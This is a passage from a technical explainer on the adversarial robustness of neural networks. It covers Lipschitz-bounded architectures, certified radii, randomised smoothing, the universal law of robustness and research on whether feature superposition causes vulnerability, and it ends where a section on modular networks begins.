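A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant equal to W's largest singular value, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. ReLU and most other activation functions have a constant of about 1. Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network, so the bound for twelve layers is 2¹² = 4,096 if each layer has a bound of 2, and 1 if each has a bound of 1.

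The product can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose the odd-numbered layers double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the even-numbered layers do the opposite. Every layer has a bound of 2, so the product for twelve layers is again 4,096. But each pair of layers cancels out, so the network returns its input unchanged and its true constant is 1.

Orthogonal matrices, for which WᵀW = I, avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so no layer stretches a vector that a later layer shrinks back. Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value also gives a bound of 1, but the layer then shrinks vectors along directions with smaller singular values, and over many layers this can bring the scores closer together.

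Only some ways of imposing the limit belong to the architecture. A penalty in the loss can push the weights towards orthogonality, but this is part of training and makes them only approximately orthogonal. Other designs build the limit into the layer, so it holds whatever the network learns. One of them learns an unrestricted matrix θ and uses the weight matrix W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, W is a rotation by an angle learned in training.

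Recomputing such layers at every step slows training. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead starts from orthogonal matrices and updates them by small rotations, which need at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. To save time, it approximates each rotation by the first few terms of a series. This leaves small errors that accumulate, so it restores exact orthogonality once per pass through the data.

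### What the limit costs

A plain ReLU network whose layers all have a bound of 1 cannot compute some functions that satisfy the limit, such as the absolute value |x|. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. An ordinary network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To keep both layers within the limit, the network must divide the pair (x, −x) by √2 before applying ReLU and divide the sum by √2 afterward, which gives |x|/2. ReLU sets one of the two numbers to zero, and no later layer may scale up the other to compensate.

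The GroupSort activation sorts small groups of numbers instead of setting any to zero. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|. A residual layer with ReLU can also compute |x|, as x + 2·ReLU(−x), and the layer as a whole has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Brau and colleagues report that both designs can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the proofs cover only networks with a single output, and a classifier has one output per class.

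### From a gap in scores to a certified radius

Let L be a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A change δ to the image moves the list of class scores by some vector Δ, whose length is at most L·‖δ‖₂. The gap between the top class a and a rival b changes by Δₐ − Δ_b. This is largest when one score falls by as much as the other rises, which gives

|Δₐ − Δ_b| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

The label can't change while the right-hand side is smaller than the gap. This is the condition from the first section, and it gives

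certified radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

Suppose the top two scores are 1.9 and 1.2, and L = 1. The radius is then 0.7/1.414 ≈ 0.495, so the image is certified at a budget of 108/255, or about 0.42, but not at 0.5. With L = 4,096, the same scores would give a radius of 0.00012.

A large gap between the top two class scores doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on how quickly the gap can shrink as the input changes. Brau and colleagues mapped the gap around one CIFAR-10 image and found that in an ordinary ResNet-56 it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

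The architecture supplies the bound, but the gap between the correct class's score and the others has to come from training. A common method subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score during training, so the loss stays high unless the original score is well above the others. Without a method like this, the certificates are valid but their radii are close to zero.

### Certified accuracy so far

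LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy of the Lipschitz networks that Hu and colleagues compare at nearly every radius. BRONet, from 2025, is a convolutional network with orthogonal layers. The last three columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 budgets:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
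| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size, the new architecture adds between 0.6 and 3.4 points. Training on generated images adds 12 points to BRONet at the largest budget. So even where the architecture provides the guarantee, the training data have more influence on how many images it covers.

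On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius with 86 million parameters, using generated images as extra training data. LipNeXt is only half a point ahead despite being 23 times larger, though it was trained without the extra data. A separately trained LipNeXt has only 41.0% clean accuracy but certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1, against 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison.

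Accuracy measured under attack is much higher than certified accuracy. The RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10 average 76.36% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at the smaller budget of 0.42. On ImageNet, the ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained kept 56.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, while LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 22.4% at a budget of 1. Part of the difference arises because a certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper one. The loss of clean accuracy on ImageNet, however, is a real drawback.

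The certificates also guarantee little robustness under the more common ℓ∞ budgets. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the standard conversion, in which a change's ℓ2 size can be up to √d times its ℓ∞ size, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. An ℓ2 certificate at 108/255 therefore guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to just under 2/255, and certifying the usual 8/255 this way would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

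Certificates can also be wrong, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic and computers round. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that certified a network as robust on 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. A common method for estimating a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early gives a bound that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

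### Why attention has no global bound

In a transformer, each token's output is a weighted average over all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between them. A dot product multiplies one part of the input by another, so the effect of changing one token depends on the size of the others.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, t, R and −R, and set all the learned weights to 1. The output for the token t is

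(t·e^(t²) + R·e^(tR) − R·e^(−tR)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tR) + e^(−tR))

At t = 0 its slope is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Because R can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant covers every input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no such constant.

Real tokens have a limited size, partly because of normalisation layers. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives a bound for this case, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. Like batch normalisation, the normalisation layers also magnify any change when they divide by a very small spread.

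Several replacements for dot-product attention have a Lipschitz bound. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting bound depends on the number of tokens but not on their magnitude. LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, compares tokens by a scaled cosine similarity, which does not depend on their magnitude, and also replaces the normalisation and residual connections.

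Other designers drop attention. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) starts from a vision transformer that moves information around by shifting parts of the image's representation. LipNeXt also uses shifts, because Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position in each block. Without the shifts, its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt, the strongest Lipschitz network in the comparison, therefore uses neither ordinary convolutions nor attention. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

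### Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep a bound on language models throughout training. An ordinary residual connection computes x + block(x), so even a block with a constant of 1 can double the bound, and twelve such blocks bring it back to 4,096. They used a weighted average instead,

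((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x)

where N is the number of layers. This has a bound of 1 if the block does. They also removed layer normalisation, divided the attention scores by the dimension d instead of √d, and limited the size of every weight matrix after each update. Accuracy here means the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

| Model and text | Parameters | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
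|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, Shakespeare | 2 million | below 2 | 60% |
| Bounded, internet text | 145 million | 10 | 21.2% |
| Bounded, internet text | 145 million | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Bounded, internet text | 145 million | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary transformer, internet text | 145 million | none | 39.4% |

The Shakespeare model has only three layers, and the public baseline it beat may have been poorly tuned. On internet text, keeping the bound small enough to be useful cut accuracy by nearly half. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would give a certified radius of practically zero.

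That bound is probably very loose, because the network works far from its theoretical worst case. On one large batch of text, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two small CIFAR-10 networks, each with about 45% clean accuracy. The one with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger ℓ2 changes than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. The two were trained with different optimisers as well as different weight limits, so the bound may not explain the whole difference in robustness.

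In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) design an attention layer that moves each token a short step downhill on a convex function that the other tokens define. Two points that take sufficiently short steps down the same smooth convex function never move further apart, so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 for each token, however many others there are. They prove that a deep network of such layers can approximate any function with the same property. But the constant of 1 holds only while the other tokens stay fixed. When those change too, the bound is finite but can depend on the network's depth. This second bound is the one that applies when an attacker alters a whole image, because that changes all of its tokens at once.

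An ℓ2 radius has no obvious meaning for text. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 method that bounds each layer with respect to edit distance, so that one run of the network certifies how many edits to the text will leave its answer unchanged.

### The universal law of robustness

If a small Lipschitz constant is the goal, a network may need many more parameters to reach it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as fitting it at all, where d is the number of inputs. For n training examples and p parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, any network that fits the data more closely than the noise should allow has

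Lipschitz constant ≥ √(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each. About 50,000 parameters could be enough to fit the labels, but under the universal law of robustness, the network's Lipschitz constant would then be at least 55. Reducing this lower bound to 1 takes about 154 million parameters.

The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The labels contain some noise. Otherwise a simple, smooth function might fit them perfectly.
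2. The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters aren't astronomically large.
3. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs, as happens with high-dimensional Gaussian data.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share, so it fits one random label with probability at most about e^(−d/L²), and n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. One of them is likely to fit all n labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

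The theorem covers every smoothly parametrised design, so no choice of layers avoids this limit. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one doesn't avoid it either. The limit no longer applies if training stops before the network starts to fit the noise.

But the law gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues apply it to networks made of several sub-networks in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, and note that it doesn't guarantee that larger models are more robust. For example, when LipNeXt was trained without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, although both networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

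Bubeck and Sellke also made an estimate for ImageNet, which they called highly speculative. They guessed that the images have far fewer effective dimensions than pixel values and concluded that a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. However, they cite another estimate of about 40 effective dimensions, which would give only about 6 × 10⁸ parameters for their count of 14 million images. They warn that such estimates may not suit the theorem, so the law is of little use for deciding how large a real network should be.

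Later work has explored the theorem's assumptions. The original theorem concerns squared error, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the argument to classifiers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

### Certifying any architecture with noise

Randomised smoothing needs no special layers. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an existing classifier on each copy, and returns the class predicted most often. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks it alongside Lipschitz networks as the best certified defence against ℓ2 changes.

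Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes under it. The certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote much, however erratic the classifier is. Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Smoothing therefore provides a Lipschitz bound that doesn't depend on the architecture, and works even for a transformer that has no such bound itself. The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the original classifier.

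More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. A common remedy, also used in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), is to clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Ordinary pretrained classifiers can then label the copies for the vote. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, and that training the classifier to handle these errors raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

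The main drawback is the amount of computation. Nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so the certificate relies on a statistical estimate. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, 1,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only about 1.23, and 100,000 raise it to 1.91. According to Hu and colleagues, certifying an image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs, which is why most tests use at most 1,000 images. A Lipschitz network needs one run, and its certificate has no statistical error.

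Architecture still matters if the noise is added inside the network instead of to the image. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) compares places to add this noise. Noise added just after the layer that turns image patches into tokens behaved as the theory requires. When the noise was added after an attention block, the network learned to cancel it during training, so accuracy stayed the same at every noise level and the method did not certify any robustness.

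## Does keeping features separate make a network robust?

The designs in the previous section limit how much a layer can magnify a change, regardless of what the layer represents. Other research attributes fragility to how a network stores information. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "has fur" or "is written in French". If a network has more features than dimensions, the features' representations must overlap, and an attacker may be able to change one feature by making small changes to many others.

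Three claims about overlap between features tend to appear together: overlap makes networks fragile, adversarial training reduces it, and an architecture that prevents it could make a network robust without reducing accuracy too much. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, adversarial training might reduce overlap only as a side effect of whatever makes the network robust.

### A toy model of superposition

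Superposition is a network's storing of more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built networks small enough to show exactly how it works. The input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter one, Wx, and the same matrix then reads the features back:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and the offsets b to bring x′ close to x. Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature, and the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between these directions. If two directions are at right angles, their dot product is zero. Otherwise, reading one feature also picks up part of the other.

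Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. Suppose the network stores five features there instead, as arrows of length 1 spaced 72° apart. Before the offset and the ReLU, the readout of the first feature is

x₁ + 0.31x₂ − 0.81x₃ − 0.81x₄ + 0.31x₅

If only the second feature is present, with a value of 1, the readout of the first is 0.31, a false signal that an offset of −0.31 removes. If only the third is present, the readout is −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero. The offset also weakens the true signal, from 1 to 0.69 when only the first feature is present. With the offset, a false signal gets through only when several features are present together. If each feature appears independently in 5% of inputs, both neighbours of the first appear together in 0.25%. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

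An attacker doesn't have to wait for a rare combination. With a budget of ε per feature, the attacker raises the first, second and fifth features and lowers the third and fourth. The readout then moves by

ε × (1 + 0.31 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.31) = 3.24ε

With five dimensions, the network could store all the features at right angles, and the readout would move by only ε. Under an ℓ2 budget the gap is smaller: the readout moves by 1.58ε with two dimensions and ε with five. In general, for M features spread evenly over d dimensions, the ℓ2 shift is ε√(M/d), so packing 100 features into 20 dimensions gives a shift of about 2.24ε.

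A factor of √5 is modest, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can exploit overlap in one layer after another. If each of twelve layers magnified a change by √5, together they would magnify it 15,625 times, though a real network's layers might not all reach their worst case on the same input.

The toy model also lets the attacker change features directly, whereas someone attacking an image classifier changes pixels, and one feature can depend on thousands of them. Keeping features separate can't be enough to make a network robust. The linear classifier in the first section computes a single score, so it has no overlapping features, yet a budget of 8/255 was enough to shift that score by 0.96.

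### Does overlap cause fragility?

Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more vulnerable as the number of features per dimension rose, but they hesitated to say how much this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment to networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied overlap indirectly by training 30 networks on data of different sparsity, because sparser data leads a network to pack in more features. Each attack could change the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length.

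With the kind of attack that Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability also rose with features per dimension under a one-step gradient attack, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. So the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, make the networks with more overlap look less vulnerable.

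Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied classification instead. Their inputs contain separate pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. They could therefore recompute the correct label after an attack and discount any attack that had really changed it. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. Robust accuracy fell as they packed more classes into each dimension:

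| Size of the network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added difficulty of having more classes can't explain the drop, because the network kept 87.2% accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class to be at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then didn't change the evidence for that class. These results are good evidence that overlap can cause fragility, at least where the attacker can change features directly.

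Their comparison of attacks with theory is less informative. The best ℓ2 attack for turning class j into class k is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where Wₑ is the compressing matrix and w_k is the direction that the network uses to read class k. The changes that PGD found pointed almost exactly this way, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But in any linear network this formula is simply the gradient of the difference between two scores, so PGD should follow it whether or not the classes overlap.

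Stevinson and colleagues then turned to photographs. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, and put a bottleneck of two to ten dimensions just before the final classification. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlap between the class directions predicted these side effects well when the bottleneck was narrow. Overlap here is the average cosine similarity between class directions, ignoring signs, and the attack budget is 2/255:

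| Bottleneck | Overlap | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 dimensions | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 dimensions | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 dimensions | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlations show that overlap affects an attack's side effects, but they don't show that overlap makes the attack possible. Widening the bottleneck cut overlap to a fifth, but robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, while clean accuracy rose by more than 31. Even with the widest bottleneck, the network lost most of its accuracy under attacks with a quarter of the usual budget.

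Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that fragility isn't just due to a lack of capacity. It is also evidence that removing overlap at the last layer does little to improve robustness. The bottleneck leaves the earlier layers as narrow as before, so overlap there may still matter. They claim that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary.

### Does adversarial training reduce overlap?

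Keeping features separate does make toy networks more robust. Gorton and Lewis trained new networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, and these stored fewer features per dimension than ordinarily trained networks at the same sparsity. In the pair they examined closely, the ordinarily trained network had about twice as much overlap between features as the adversarially trained one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their overlap would suggest, so overlap can't fully explain their robustness.

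Measuring overlap in a real network is harder because nobody knows its true features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large set of directions and rebuild each of a layer's activations from only a few of them. They applied these autoencoders to ResNet-18 networks that another team had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. (They list the layer widths of a ResNet-50, so the description contains an error.) When limited to 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less overlap and say they have no other hypothesis to explain it.

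Another possibility is that a robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, which would make its activations simpler and easier to rebuild no matter how it stores them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has tested such confounds.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many directions an attack activates. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, which we would expect if PGD works by activating many overlapping features. A one-step attack raised the average only to 128.

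Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and got a different answer. They too train a sparse autoencoder, but then compute each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and from these shares an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four directions with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

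They applied PGD adversarial training to small fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18, using three image datasets. The effective number of features grew to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks, but often fell on ten-class tasks, by up to 60%. Fully connected networks with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the number in the late layers grew to up to four times the original. The late layers gained none when the network was a quarter of its usual width.

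These results contradict the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence against the claim that overlap causes fragility, because a wide layer may have room for extra features without more overlap. The measure also depends on how well the autoencoder works, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it only for comparisons, not as a literal count. Shi and colleagues conclude from the conflicting results that shared directions are linked to vulnerability in controlled examples, but that it is still unknown how common this mechanism is in deep networks or whether fragility requires it.

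### Brittle patterns in the data

The title of Gorton and Lewis's paper is a reply to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues argued that images contain patterns that predict the correct label but can be reversed by a small change, and that people don't notice these patterns. A network trained only for accuracy uses them because they help it predict labels, and an attacker then reverses them. On this view, the fragility comes from the data, and a network would learn it even if it kept its features separate.

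In their best-known experiment, they altered each training image until a network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. Almost every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on this set classified many unaltered images correctly. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also helps a network recognise real members of the new class.

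Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack works by activating combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, so a new network could learn something true from it. The new network would have to arrange its features similarly. In the toy classifier, whether networks did so depended on the data. When the input features occurred independently, different training runs produced different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Brittle patterns explain transfer more simply, since networks trained on the same data would learn the same patterns. But both accounts can explain it, so transfer alone doesn't favour either.

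Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The experiment used the same toy model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but multiplied the values of 30 features by 6 to make them strong and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. With ordinary training, it kept all 100 at the two highest levels of sparsity.

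The exact match is unsurprising given the set-up. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attacker could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, and trying to store it would only add errors. "Non-robust" here means weak, whereas the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described are informative about an image's class. Elimadi tests no real networks and acknowledges that the toy version is an approximation.

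If Elimadi's proposal is right, there is less reason to design networks to reduce overlap between features. The robustness could come entirely from dropping brittle features, which would also reduce overlap. In that case, an architecture that kept the same features but reduced their overlap would gain little robustness.

Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. Bereska (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness*, describes them as distinct but not mutually exclusive, and Stevinson and colleagues present theirs as a complement to existing explanations. But the two accounts differ on what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues treat brittleness as a property of the pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that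 decide the class.

A network with enough dimensions to store every feature separately would help show whether overlap or brittle patterns are the main cause of fragility. Such a network should be much more robust, even with ordinary training, if the main cause is overlap, but should remain fragile if it is brittle patterns. The vision transformer with the widest bottleneck comes closest to this. It remained fragile, which favours the brittle-pattern explanation, although only its last layer had room to keep the classes apart.

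### What would it cost to keep features apart?

The most direct way to prevent overlap is to make the network wider. Stevinson and colleagues did this in the toy model by giving it one dimension per class, which took only six dimensions. A language model would need much more width. Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, chooses each next token from over 128,000 possibilities using a representation with 4,096 dimensions. Giving each token its own direction at right angles to the rest would take about 31 times the width, and a matrix connecting two layers of that width would have nearly 1,000 times as many parameters. These estimates count only the output tokens, not the features that the model uses internally.

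Extra width doesn't guarantee separation either. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, varying only the weight decay. With light weight decay, 29 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's representations of images. With the heaviest, 6 dimensions were enough, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The architecture limits how many features a network can store separately, but training affects how much of that capacity it uses.

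The alternative is to keep the network the same width and store fewer features, which discards information. Gorton and Lewis expect this trade-off to be unavoidable if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, because superposition lets a small network behave like a much larger one.

Some designers aim instead for neurons that each respond to a single feature. This makes the neurons easier to interpret, but it is a different goal from preventing overlap. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores one feature in the direction (1, 1)/√2 and another in the direction (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so neither feature disturbs the other. Rotating the directions to line up with the neurons would give each neuron a single feature, but it wouldn't change how far an attacker could move either readout.

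In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Kong and colleagues split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. The new neurons mixed fewer features and the networks became more accurate on ordinary inputs, but splitting the neurons at random worked nearly as well. Accuracy on ordinary inputs does not measure robustness to attacks. Elhage and colleagues also predicted less superposition in networks divided into experts, only some of which run on each input, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this.

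Bereska and colleagues cite other work that reports gains in robustness from feature disentanglement, which trains a network to represent different properties separately, and from lateral inhibition, an architectural change that makes active units suppress others. They mention both as background and give no results under adaptive attacks. The decisive experiment for superposition would change the architecture to limit overlap, for example with an activation function called the softmax linear unit, and then measure robustness. They list this as future work. Until someone does it in a real network, there is little basis for claiming that such an architecture would be robust at an acceptable accuracy.

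### Decoupled Networks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupled Networks*, proposed an architecture that separates two other things. A convolution compares a small patch of its input, x, with a filter of learned weights, w, by taking their dot product:

w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. One number therefore mixes the patch's strength, ‖x‖, with how well its pattern matches the filter. Liu and colleagues observed that in ordinary networks the angle mostly reflects the class of the image, while the length reflects variation within a class. They replaced the product with h(‖w‖, ‖x‖) · g(θ), so that a designer can choose the magnitude term h and the angle term g separately. In the versions they attacked, the output can't exceed a fixed limit:

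- SphereConv ignores the patch's strength, so h is constant.
- BallConv lets h grow with the patch's strength up to a threshold ρ and then holds it constant.
- TanhConv replaces this sharp threshold with a smooth curve, tanh(‖x‖/ρ).

Limiting a filter's output doesn't keep features from overlapping, since two filters can still point in similar directions. It can also limit the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the argument for robustness, but SphereConv doesn't do this in general. For example, if a filter points along (1, 0), the constant h is 1, and the patch is very faint, (0.01, 0), the output is 1 because the filter and patch point the same way. Adding 0.01 to the patch's second value turns the patch by 45° and lowers the output to 0.71, while an ordinary convolution's output wouldn't change. Liu and colleagues point out this sensitivity to faint patches and designed BallConv to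 avoid it.

They tested a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The adversarial training used one-step attacks, and the transferred attack was built on an ordinary convolutional network. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Attack | Ordinary convolution | SphereConv | BallConv | TanhConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 85.35 | 88.58 | 91.13 | 91.45 |
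| Ordinary | One step | 18.82 | 43.64 | 50.47 | 52.60 |
| Ordinary | 20 steps | 8.67 | 8.89 | 7.74 | 10.18 |
| Adversarial | None | 83.70 | 87.41 | 87.47 | 87.54 |
| Adversarial | One step | 78.96 | 85.98 | 82.20 | 81.46 |
| Adversarial | 20 steps | 7.96 | 35.07 | 17.38 | 19.86 |
| Adversarial | One step, transferred | 77.57 | 76.29 | 78.67 | 80.38 |

With ordinary training, the networks that gain a lot against the one-step attack lose that advantage against the 20-step attack, where every network does about as well as guessing. SphereConv with adversarial training has the best result, at 35.07% accuracy. But the ordinary network it beats had suffered catastrophic overfitting and resisted almost nothing except one-step attacks. A larger network with a conventional design, which Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step attacks, had 45.8% accuracy at the same perturbation budget.

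The SphereConv results also show one of the warning signs of a bad test. After adversarial training, the network kept 85.98% accuracy under a one-step attack that used its own gradients, but only 76.29% under a transferred attack made without access to the network. The gap for the ordinary convolution was 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues also used DeepFool, which follows gradients to search for the smallest change that alters the label, and it needed larger changes to fool the decoupled networks.

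None of these attacks was adaptive. An adaptive attack might replace the magnitude term with a smoother function when computing gradients, or use random search to avoid gradients. Liu and colleagues speculate that SphereConv resists the 20-step attack because its constraint distorts the data so strongly that following the gradient achieves little. If so, at least part of its apparent robustness comes from gradient masking.

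## Do networks built from modules resist attack better?

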